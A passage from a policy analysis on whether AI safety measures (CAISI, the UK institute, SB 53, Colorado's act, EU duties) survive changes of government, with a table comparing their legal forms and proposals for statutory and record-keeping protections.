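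Oversight may be the change with the most immediate effect. From January, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas, and WilmerHale expects them to ask what evaluations CAISI is doing and how changes in its leadership and staff have affected its independence. They could recover some of the information the centre stopped publishing without passing a law.

Bracy also reports that Democrats gained governorships, attorney general posts and state legislative chambers, so more states may pass AI laws. Manny Rutinel, one of the main authors of Colorado's original act, won a seat in the House.

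### What protects a measure

The table compares what happened to each measure.

| Measure | Legal form | Change of government or political pressure | What survived by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the proposed reporting rule | Executive action | Biden to Trump, 2025 | Neither the order nor the rule |
| US testing institute | Agency office | Biden to Trump, 2025 | The body and its testing role, with less independence |
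| UK testing institute | Government body without legal powers of access | Conservative to Labour, 2024; a new prime minister by 2026 | The institute, under a new name |
| California's SB 53 | State law | Federal attempts at preemption | The whole law |
| Colorado's AI Act | State law, not yet in effect | Lawsuits and local opposition | A lighter law based on notice |
| EU high-risk duties | EU law, not yet in effect | Pressure to simplify rules | The duties, 12 to 16 months late |
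| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Federal law with an expiry date | Obama to Trump to Biden to Trump | The law, after two lapses |

A statute protects a measure from a new president or minister, because repealing it takes a legislative majority. The two institutes have survived without a statute, but survival is a weak test, since only the British one has kept much of its public role. Besides keeping CAISI open, a statute could require it to publish its results, except where they would help an attacker, and limit the reasons for dismissing its director.

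A reporting law also loses most of its value if the legislature leaves it in force but removes the funding for reading the reports. Britain's latest budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services, though the government has not said how much the institute will receive.

Industry support helps a measure survive but can also weaken it. Companies lobbied for the law on sharing cyber threat information because it protected them from lawsuits. AI developers benefit from government testing when officials bring classified knowledge of biological or cyber threats, but they benefit less from an audit that might embarrass them. A measure that depends on their support may therefore last longest in its least demanding form.

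When several jurisdictions have similar laws, safety requirements can survive a repeal in one of them. Suppose California, New York and Illinois each had a 20% chance of repealing their laws within ten years. If those decisions were independent, the chance of all three repealing them would be 0.8%, and developers would have to keep producing safety frameworks as long as one law remained. Congress could remove that protection with a single preemption law. It could not repeal European duties, so the EU's rules are valuable to Americans even where they duplicate state laws.

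All these protections also make a failed measure harder to end. Legislators can reduce the problem by making the basic duty to report permanent and letting an agency change the forms, thresholds and deadlines. They can also protect the records separately, for example by requiring officials to keep every report for ten years and pass the collection to a successor body if theirs closes. A new government could then stop collecting information without destroying what had already been collected.
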